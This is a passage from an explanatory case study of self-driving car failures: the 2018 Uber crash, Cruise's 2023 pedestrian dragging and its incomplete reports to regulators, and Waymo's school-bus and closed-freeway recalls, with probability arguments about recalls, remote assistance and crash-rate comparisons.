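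An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg 243 feet ahead on a lit road. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. That figure is cautious, because the car needed only about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph, which left closer to 2.7 seconds to start braking.

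### Cause and punishment

In November 2019 the NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, and attributed all three to a weak safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment.

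The board recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle standards, require a safety report from every company testing on public roads and assess whether the company's safeguards were adequate. It told Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test, with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications. It asked the national association of motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same, and it asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

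Uber settled with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reported. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county. Polk (2019) concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but she did not explain why in her letter.

The case against Vasquez then went back to the local office. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed it, the court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour.

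### Who controlled what

| What could have been different | Who controlled it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The driver watches the road | Vasquez | Crash avoided or less severe |
| Volvo's emergency braking stays on | Uber, with Volvo's help | Crash avoided in 17 of 20 simulations |
| The software keeps tracking histories and allows for jaywalking | Uber | Braking starts over 4 seconds before impact |
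| The car has a second operator | Uber | Unknown, but a colleague might have discouraged phone use |
| Supervisors check the recordings | Uber | Unknown, but they could have found earlier phone use |
| The state reviews testing plans | Arizona | Unknown |

At the sentencing, the prosecutor said Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. She knew the rule and broke it, so it was reasonable to hold her legally responsible for that. But she could not change anything else in the table. Uber controlled most of it and had months to consider its choices. It had also caught 18 operators using their phones, even though it checked only occasionally, so it had good reason to expect another to do the same.

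Visual Expert, a website that criticises both the police and NTSB analyses of the crash, argues that the board's conclusion contradicts its own evidence on how badly people supervise self-driving cars. This slightly overstates the problem, because the board can consistently hold that Vasquez's inattention led directly to the crash and that Uber should have expected such inattention. The NTSB also doesn't assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. The criminal case is harder to defend, because the only person punished had far less control over the risk than Uber did.

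### Testing and rules after the crash

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. Uber resumed testing in December 2018, but only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car had two operators again, and a new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

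The software now kept an object's history when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere. Uber had also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but that result covers only low speeds, at which a car has more time to check a hazard before it needs to brake hard. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would take priority. Uber had given the technical conflict between the systems as its reason for switching the braking off, and the two companies resolved it in about nine months. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, in December 2020.

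The rules changed more slowly. Pennsylvania issued guidance in July 2018 that called for a second operator or extra training in tests above 25 mph. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied. In November 2019, other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had. Federal safety reports were also voluntary. Only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California.

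California made companies report how often their software or drivers ended autonomous mode. The NTSB noted a criticism that this could backfire, because a company can improve its figures by letting the software keep driving when it should hand over control. This would reduce the false alarms in the company's reports but might increase misses on the road.

In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The order gives regulators better data, but only after a crash, whereas the NTSB had wanted them to examine testing plans beforehand. No federal standard required the emergency braking that Uber switched off in 2018. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a standard requiring emergency braking, including for pedestrians, in new cars and light trucks.

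Some companies now run cars with nobody behind the wheel. That removes the inattentive supervisor, but it also means no one in the car can take over, even after a collision.

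## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: a fallback manoeuvre that injured

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi, which had nobody on board, stopped and then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company about 80 per cent owned by General Motors (GM). Pulling over was a fallback manoeuvre, which an automated vehicle performs to reach a safe state after a fault or crash.

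Cruise (2024) later released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent, both of which it had hired. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report leaves out GM's internal discussions. Exponent based its speeds and distances largely on the car's own recordings, so they are less open to doubt than the law firm's conclusions about what people intended.

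### The crash

The taxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both set off, and a woman began to cross the road on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the taxi's lane and into the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her. The early speeds in the table come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a safety engineer's reconstruction from the two reports. The rest come from Exponent.

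| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Taxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the taxi's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the taxi's lane, with the taxi 21.5 feet from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | 18.6 | The taxi's front bumper hits her |
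| 1.78 | 0 | The taxi stops on top of her |
| 1.83 to 8.8 | Up to 7.7 | The taxi drives about 20 feet with her underneath, then stops for good |

The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second.

### Why the software pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's software could make an emergency stop and leave the car where it was, or move it to the edge of the road, which Cruise called an "outermost lane stop". According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car had hit it, and how severe the collision seemed. In this case a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the software recorded a side impact, which it ranked as less serious, so the car pulled over.

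The software worked out where an impact had happened from the object's tracked position just before contact. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its laser sensors could detect little of her except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car.

The taxi's software had been losing track of the pedestrian for about two seconds. Before that, it had tracked her correctly for more than half a minute and had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. It used those paths only to check whether she or the Nissan would get in the taxi's way, and did not account for what would happen if they hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the software recognised her only intermittently. It braked because something unidentified was in the road ahead.

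Exponent concluded that the wrong position, not the missing label, caused the pull-over. Cruise's collision software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable person, so it responded to an unidentified object as it would have to a pedestrian.

A mistake in the map, which had the edge of the outermost lane wrong, contributed. The taxi was already in that lane, where the rule would have let it stay. Correcting either the position or the map would apparently have kept the taxi still.

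The car had other evidence that something was badly wrong. Its anti-lock brakes had engaged as the left front wheel ran over her. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. Two seconds into the pull-over, the traction control engaged because her body was resisting the car's motion. Two seconds later, the software detected that the left rear wheel was turning differently from the others. It never registered that a person was under the car, but it treated the difference as a mechanical fault and brought the car to a halt over the next three seconds. Otherwise the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

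### When moving is safe

A car that stops in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Stranded Cruise taxis had already blocked San Francisco streets and drawn heavy criticism, which Koopman suggests may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. But clearing the lane can injure someone if the car fails to detect that they are trapped underneath it.

| | Someone is under or against the car | Nobody is near the car |
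|---|---|---|
| **Stay put** | Rescuers can free the person where she lies | The lane stays blocked, and another vehicle may hit the car |
| **Pull over** | The car drags or crushes her | The lane clears, and the risk of a second crash falls |

Engineers call the end state of a fallback manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". As Koopman points out, the risk may not be minimal, because the standard that defines the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Cruise's safe fail mechanism relied on the same object tracking that had just failed, while the car's body was blocking its sensors.

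Let q be the probability that someone is under or against the car, D the harm of moving if so, and B the harm of staying put when moving would have been safe. By the same reasoning as Elkan's rule, the car should pull over only if

$$q < \frac{B}{B+D}$$

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a city street for a few minutes, the car should move only if the chance that someone is there is at most 0.01 per cent. When a car has just hit an unidentified object in a crosswalk, the chance is higher than that. On a motorway at night, a stationary car could cause a fatal pile-up, so staying still is much more dangerous and moving could be right even at a higher chance.

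The car could also have waited for advice from Cruise's remote assistance team, contractors in Arizona who connected within about five seconds of the impact. By then the taxi was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a brief wait for their advice would have been worth the blocked traffic. A brief wait might not have been enough, since their video was slightly delayed and they would have needed to recognise what they were seeing. Koopman thinks they seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but according to Fortune (2024), the internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw.

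Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023 and said the update would have kept the taxi where it was. It estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total, so on that estimate the chance of at least one such collision by then was between 5 and 39 per cent. Cruise may have been unlucky, or it may have underestimated the risk. The recall addressed the software's response after a collision but not its failure to anticipate one in the next lane.

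### What Cruise left out

Early news stories blamed the taxi and didn't mention the Nissan. Cruise's leaders had a short video that proved these stories wrong, and they spent much of the night trying to correct them. Staff told reporters that the taxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted on an internal channel that the taxi had moved again with the pedestrian underneath. Senior leaders discussed this a few hours later and decided not to correct the statement, which staff kept giving to reporters that day.

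More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed government officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself". Notes from a meeting to prepare for the call with the federal regulator NHTSA record the deputy general counsel's view that the car's second movement was the "Biggest issue candidly". During the call, the video kept freezing, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

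Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. An hour later it filed a written report that omitted the dragging, although the rules required "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who drafted the report said he hadn't known about the dragging. According to Koopman, internal messages show that the deputy general counsel and the communications director both approved a version without it. The ten-day update also left it out. Cruise included the dragging only in its 30-day report, after consulting GM.

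Accounts differ on how much of the video state officials saw. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the video shown at its meeting with Cruise ended at the taxi's first stop, and that the department learned of the rest from another agency. Quinn Emanuel believed that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video, but a forensic review could not determine which version it was, and the firm interviewed no regulators. City transport, police and fire officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise, which is evidence against a company-wide plan to hide it.

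Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. The finding on intent looks weaker now that Cruise has accepted responsibility for a federal criminal charge of submitting a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation.

### The price of the omission

| Date | Consequence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
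| October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits | The dragging and the failure to disclose it |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls its software | The dragging |
| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine | A false report |

The criminal case ended in a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, explains that prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms. Both payments were penalties for Cruise's reporting, not for the injury.

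The sums were tiny for a business that GM hoped would earn $50 billion in revenue by 2030. GM's chief executive had repeated that forecast in June 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that Cruise's chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi programme in December 2024. NHTSA closed its investigation the next month, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) recorded that Cruise had ceased business operations.

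Koopman thinks the poor communication, more than the crash, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. He may well be right about the suspension. Cruise had a software fix within about a month, and if it had explained the dragging on the first morning, California might have settled for a short pause. But the DMV also judged the cars unsafe, which would have justified a suspension even if Cruise had been candid. GM's decision came more than a year later, and GM attributed it to growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The omission made that decision more likely, but it is impossible to say by how much.

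On 3 October Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, and the chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it. The chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The cars kept running with the same defect for another three weeks, which put other road users at risk too. If all 950 cars had driven 100 miles a day from the crash until the halt on 26 October, Cruise's estimate would imply a 2 to 20 per cent chance of another such collision. California's regulator could not weigh that risk properly until it received the full video on 13 October.

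### Would a human have done better?

Quinn Emanuel stressed that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan's driver, who hit the woman and fled. Exponent added that a reasonable driver in the taxi's place would probably have hit her too. The taxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. At night, people typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard, and stopping from the taxi's speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds.

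This is a fair defence of a human driver, but software can react faster. Exponent calculated that a braking command at the moment she landed in the lane would have avoided contact completely. This result is hard to reconcile with Exponent's summary, which suggests the collision may have been unavoidable, or with Cruise's January 2024 statement that its car "unavoidably struck her". Koopman also notes that the taxi had more than doubled its speed while she was walking across its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

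The defence fails altogether for the dragging. Exponent itself concluded that an alert and attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have carried on without investigating, though some people do drive on after a crash, as the Nissan's driver did, and a panicking driver might have pulled over without looking. The Nissan's driver was responsible for putting the woman in the taxi's path, but what happened after the taxi had stopped was the fault of Cruise's design.

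### Rules since the crash

Companies already had to report post-crash details in 2023, so the first response was to enforce that duty. The 2024 settlement with NHTSA required Cruise to submit a plan for complete crash reporting, describe its software updates and meet the agency every quarter for at least two years. Within months Cruise had no cars on the road for NHTSA to supervise, and the settlement did not bind its competitors. In June 2025 NHTSA gave all companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, which leaves more time to gather the facts but delays the regulator's first warning.

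A 2024 California law, Assembly Bill 1777, has since July 2026 required driverless cars to carry a two-way voice link between emergency responders and a remote operator. Cruise's taxi already had one, and responders used it about eight minutes after the crash to ask that the car stay where it was.

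## Waymo, 2025 and 2026: failures that returned after a software fix

Cruise had already taken its driverless taxis off the road when its software fix was ready, so there was little chance to see whether the fix worked. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept most of its service running while it repaired its cars. In autumn 2025 its robotaxis began to pass stopped school buses illegally, and in spring 2026 they drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo updated the software each time, but similar incidents continued. It reported no collisions from the school bus defect or from the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026. It also says that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That may well be true even if the fleet keeps failing in one rare situation.

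### An old feature and a new prediction

An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm while children get on or off. In Texas, other drivers must stop and stay stopped. Waymo's cars slowed down or stopped, but some then drove on before the bus had finished loading or unloading.

Waymo described the cause in a filing to the federal regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' software includes features that make a car move on if it calculates that it is blocking a priority vehicle, such as a public bus or school bus. These features had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and it drove past the bus to get out of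 the way.

The chance of this error is a product of two factors:

$$P(\text{car passes}) = P(\text{"in the way"} \mid \text{bus loading}) \times P(\text{car moves} \mid \text{"in the way"})$$

Suppose the second factor has always been 0.9. If new predictions raise the first from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, cars pass loading buses 1,000 times as often, even though the feature that moves the cars hasn't changed. Engineers who tested that feature alone would find it working as before, and those who tested the new predictions might find them more accurate on average. They would see the failure only if they tested both together with a loading school bus in the scene. Software with 100 such features has 4,950 possible pairs, and some faults need three features to coincide, so no developer can test every combination.

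| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the faulty release, which most cars receive in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on too early |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | All affected cars receive the fix |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
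| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

The new software prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of another vehicle's way. Waymo had updated every car before it filed the recall, so the recall took none of them off the road, although Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that it took cars off the road.

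Waymo's own monitoring detected the first case about a week after the release reached most of the fleet, but the last car did not get the fix for another 56 days. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. The last came while Waymo was still rolling out the fix, so that car may not have received it yet.

### What the Austin schools asked for

NHTSA had opened its investigation because of press coverage. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reported that an Atlanta television station had shown a Waymo car driving around a school bus, and that one car had passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

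Most of the known cases were in Austin, Texas. The school district documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so or planned to. TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported that five of the violations came after a letter Waymo wrote on 5 November. The district's count had reached 20 by early January.

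Waymo declined to suspend service. It believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It's hard to see how Waymo could have been sure of that so soon. If the old software illegally passed one in every 500 loading school buses, a fleet with a fix that did nothing would still have a 37 per cent chance of getting through its next 500 encounters without an incident. Waymo would need about 1,500 encounters without an incident to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen below 1 in 500. Simulations and staged tests can supply some of that evidence, but only for the situations that engineers think to include. Waymo's filing mentions "successful validation" without describing it.

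A pause during school hours would have given Waymo time to collect evidence elsewhere, but it would have lost rides. Waymo could also argue that replacing robotaxi trips with ordinary car trips might not protect the children if human drivers often pass school buses illegally. Its Safety Board looked at how often they do so before deciding on the recall.

### The car that stopped and asked

On 12 January 2026, about eight weeks after the fix had reached the whole fleet, human drivers passed a school bus in Austin while students were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Just before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo car approached the bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars in the lane beside the Waymo then passed the bus.

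The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, the off-site staff who advise driverless vehicles: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

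Asking a person is a standard way for a learned model to fail safely. Here the car was already in the safest state available, and the remote agent's wrong answer caused it to leave that state. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent made the mistake. Remote agents have to answer while traffic is waiting, and a stream of cars passing the bus could have made it look as if the bus was not loading.

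Even a reliable agent can't safely answer this question alone. Suppose that when a car stops and sends this prompt, the bus is loading 90 per cent of the time, and agents answer wrongly 2 per cent of the time, whether or not the bus is loading. Out of 1,000 prompts, agents would wrongly answer "No" for 18 of the 900 loading buses and correctly answer "No" for 98 of the other 100.

$$P(\text{loading} \mid \text{"No"}) = \frac{18}{18+98} \approx 16\%$$

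If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for no reason, then under Elkan's rule the car should go only when the chance that the bus is loading is below about 0.1 per cent. A second agent who independently answered "No" would lower the chance to about 0.4 per cent, which is still too high. The car could accept a "Yes" immediately, because a wrong "Yes" only delays the car. After a "No" that contradicts what its cameras show, it would do better to wait until the stop arm folds in or the bus leaves.

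Two days later, another Waymo car in Austin passed a bus on a route for children with special needs.

### Whether the recall worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA found most of the school bus incidents had happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the regulator's filing.

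This finding may be less bad for Waymo than it sounds, because the faulty release was on most of the fleet for only about two months before the fix, and the period afterwards was much longer. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 24 in the next eight months of school, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 3. Waymo's fleet was also growing, so the rate per car could have fallen further. Without the total, outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell. But a fix that removed the defect should have left hardly any incidents of that kind.

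Waymo said it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. That is somewhat reassuring, but schools close for much of the summer, and a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue it.

The later incidents could have the same cause as the first ones, if the fix was incomplete, or they could have other causes. The 12 January incident clearly had a different cause. The car moved because the software was unsure about the bus's signals and the agent's answer was wrong, not because the car calculated that it was in the way. The November update could not have prevented this even if it worked as Waymo intended. If most of the later incidents were like this one, Waymo fixed the defect it had described, but its description was too narrow.

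### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures followed a similar course, but Waymo attempted more repairs. The dates up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and most of the later ones come from Rivers's article on the car website CarScoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
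| 11 and 19 April | Six cases in Phoenix of cars driving past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how cars detect and respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricts freeway driving again and recalls 3,871 vehicles in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Waymo updates the software on 6 November |
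| 9 November | Three more cars enter a closed section | California bars Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then ends freeway trips nationwide |

One of the cars in May had passengers, a San Francisco couple, when it sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

In its June filing, Waymo said the failures occurred because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first reason resembles the school bus defect, in which the software also had to balance two sensible aims and ranked them wrongly. But the school bus defect came from a single release, while the freeway recall covers software going back to March 2022, so returning to an older version would not have helped.

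The June update helped cars recognize construction zones better, gave the zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made changes outside the software, including better information about planned closures and more help from remote assistance. It began sending out the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all its cars by 29 June.

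The incidents had resumed by autumn. Waymo sent out another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but on 9 November three cars drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car tried to get past police who were slowing traffic across the freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Its spokesperson noted that there were workers and equipment in the construction zones, and that the incidents had happened after earlier restrictions and corrections. The order lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem.

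On 19 November Waymo filed two new recalls. One covers junctions where police direct traffic by hand, because cars had failed to stay stopped for an officer's signals. Waymo had already updated the software for this problem. The other recall covers closed freeway lanes. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a fix, and it kept its cars off freeways in the meantime.

Roadworks are hard for a learned system to handle. Crews arrange cones differently each time, and a closure may last only one night, so neither the training data nor the map will match it exactly. A rule such as "stop whenever you see cones" would cause false alarms, and stopping on a freeway can kill people. Staying off freeways makes some trips slower, but it removes the hazard without relying on the software to recognise roadworks. Waymo had refused a similar restriction when the Austin schools asked for one a year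 earlier.

### Why the vehicle counts differ

News reports give several different numbers for these recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that one report gave 3,871 vehicles, the June figure, for the November recalls.

| Filing | Vehicles | Which vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier recall, May 2025 | 1,212 | Those with software from before the release of 7 November 2024 |
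| School bus investigation, October 2025 | 2,000 | NHTSA's estimate of the fifth-generation fleet |
| School bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Driverless cars that had received the faulty release |
| Freeway recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars able to drive on freeways without a driver |
| School bus recall query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Vehicles whose school bus fix NHTSA is reviewing |
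| Closed-lane and hand-signal recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 each | Fifth- and sixth-generation cars |

The two November recalls cover the same fleet, so adding their vehicle counts would count the same cars twice. The recall query probably covers fewer cars than the original school bus recall because Waymo has retired some since then, but this is a guess.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the earliest filing in the table, covers little more than a quarter as many vehicles as the latest one. A defect that caused one incident a month in the earlier fleet would cause nearly four a month in the later one, even if each car behaved as before. Some of the incidents in 2026 may therefore reflect fleet growth, as well as worse driving or new kinds of road.

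### One driver in thousands of cars

Each of these filings either puts the share of listed vehicles with the defect at 100 per cent or covers the whole driverless fleet, because the cars run the same software. Waymo cars with the same release will tend to make the same mistake in the same place, whereas when one human driver misreads a road sign, the next may well read it correctly. Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on a single day, as did all seven in the Bay Area.

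Averages can hide whether failures are spread out or happen together. For example, if human drivers encounter 3,000 loading school buses a day and wrongly pass one in 1,000, there will be about three incidents a day, or 300 over 100 days. A fleet with the same number of encounters could make no mistakes for 99 days, then receive a bad update and wrongly pass one bus in ten on the last day. It would also have about 300 incidents, but all on one day. Upstart's lenders had a similar problem in 2021, when many separate loans went bad together because one model had misjudged the economy.

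Shared software makes repairs faster as well. Waymo changed the behaviour of 3,067 cars in 12 days, far less time than it would take to retrain that many human drivers. In May 2026 it did something similar after finding that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Every affected car had received an interim remedy by the time Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). But a bad repair spreads just as quickly, and every repair is a software change that could interact with an older feature, as the August release did.

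Developers can limit this danger by sending a release to a few cars first, but only if those cars encounter the rare situation while someone is watching for it. Almost a month passed between the date of the August release and its broad deployment, and Waymo knows of no case from that period. If the first 100 cars each encounter two loading buses a day, and the defect appears once in 500 encounters, the first incident will occur after two and a half days on average. If the defect appears once in 20,000 encounters, the first incident will take about 100 days, and the release will probably be on every car by then.

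### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a queue of cars waiting in the opposite lane at about 8:30 a.m. The girl got out of the last car in the queue and ran into the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car was empty and travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost at once. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

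Waymo argues that a human driver would have hit her harder. The arithmetic supports this if the human is driving at the same speed. If she came into view 20 feet ahead and the car could brake at 7 m/s², a car whose software reacted in 0.3 seconds would hit her at about 5 mph. A driver who needed a full second to react would travel 25 feet before braking, and so would hit her at the full 17 mph.

But a careful driver might have gone more slowly beside a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time. At 10 mph, a driver with the same one-second reaction time would have stopped just short of her. The speed limit was 25 mph, so Waymo's car was well within the law, although a stretch with a 15 mph limit had ended only about 40 feet earlier. The comparison therefore depends on whether a human would have anticipated a child, which can't be determined from reaction times. The NTSB has not yet published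 its finding on the cause. NHTSA opened its own inquiry, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), five days after the collision.

The car then responded better than the Cruise car had in its crash. It stayed where it had stopped, and a remote agent called the emergency services. The agent later directed it to the kerb, when the girl was already out of the road. Remote assistance worked as intended here, 11 days after it had failed in Austin.

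### Fewer crashes on average

Waymo says its cars are in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers repeats in reporting the November recalls. Such a claim compares crashes per mile driven in two groups, so its reliability depends on how closely the groups match.

Averages for human drivers include drunk drivers, exhausted ones and old cars with poor brakes. A Waymo spokesperson said that its cars reduce crashes from "human impairment, distraction, or error". Someone deciding whether a city should allow robotaxis should probably count those drivers, because robotaxis would replace some of them. A sober, attentive driver in a modern car is a more demanding standard, and a better one for judging whether the software is as careful as it could be. If a company withdraws from freeways or avoids bad weather, its cars should be compared with human drivers on the same streets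 and in the same conditions.

Serious crashes are also rare, so a precise comparison with human drivers requires many miles. If human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over the same distance and the fleet had one, the fleet had 95 per cent fewer, but because of chance alone the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 72 to nearly 100 per cent. With 200 expected crashes and ten actual ones, the reduction is still 95 per cent, but the range narrows to between 91 and 98 per cent.

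Even a perfectly measured crash rate would leave out most of the failures in the recalls. A car that passes a loading school bus or drives through a construction zone with workers present does not add to the crash count if it hits no one.

When a rare situation does cause crashes, the average can still hide it. Divide driving into situations, and let w be the share of human drivers' serious crashes that happen in each one and k the fleet's crash rate there as a multiple of the human rate. Over the same mix of driving,

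$$\frac{\text{fleet's crash rate}}{\text{human crash rate}} = \sum_s w_s k_s$$

This invented example covers enough driving for humans to have 1,000 serious crashes.

| Situation | Human drivers | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One rare situation | 1 | 10 |
| All other driving | 999 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 |

The fleet has 95 per cent fewer serious crashes overall, but ten times as many in the rare situation. Eliminating those ten crashes would raise the overall reduction only to 96 per cent, so a company that judges safety by its average has little reason to hurry. But a road worker on a night shift spends far more time around closed lanes than most people, and may face more danger from the fleet than from human drivers even though the city as a whole is safer.

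A regulator could instead ask for failures per encounter, such as illegal passes per 1,000 loading school buses, whether or not anyone was hurt. NHTSA's incident count is a start, but it doesn't include the number of encounters, and the public can't see the incident total.

The example also suggests that a restriction should cover only the rare situation. Taking the whole fleet off the road would prevent the ten crashes but bring back about 1,000 if human drivers replaced it. Keeping the fleet out of the rare situation would replace those ten crashes with one and preserve the benefit everywhere else. California's freeway order takes this narrower approach, as did the Austin schools' request.

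## Surgical and household robots: learned control beside people

Surgical robots work inside patients' bodies, so they can't be kept away from people in the way that California could order Waymo's cars off the freeways. Household robots would share kitchens and bedrooms with children and frail adults. Most of the evidence on injuries comes from surgical robots that a surgeon steers by hand. Robots that choose their own movements have mainly been studied in laboratories and simulators, which can show how they fail but not how often they would hurt people in ordinary use.

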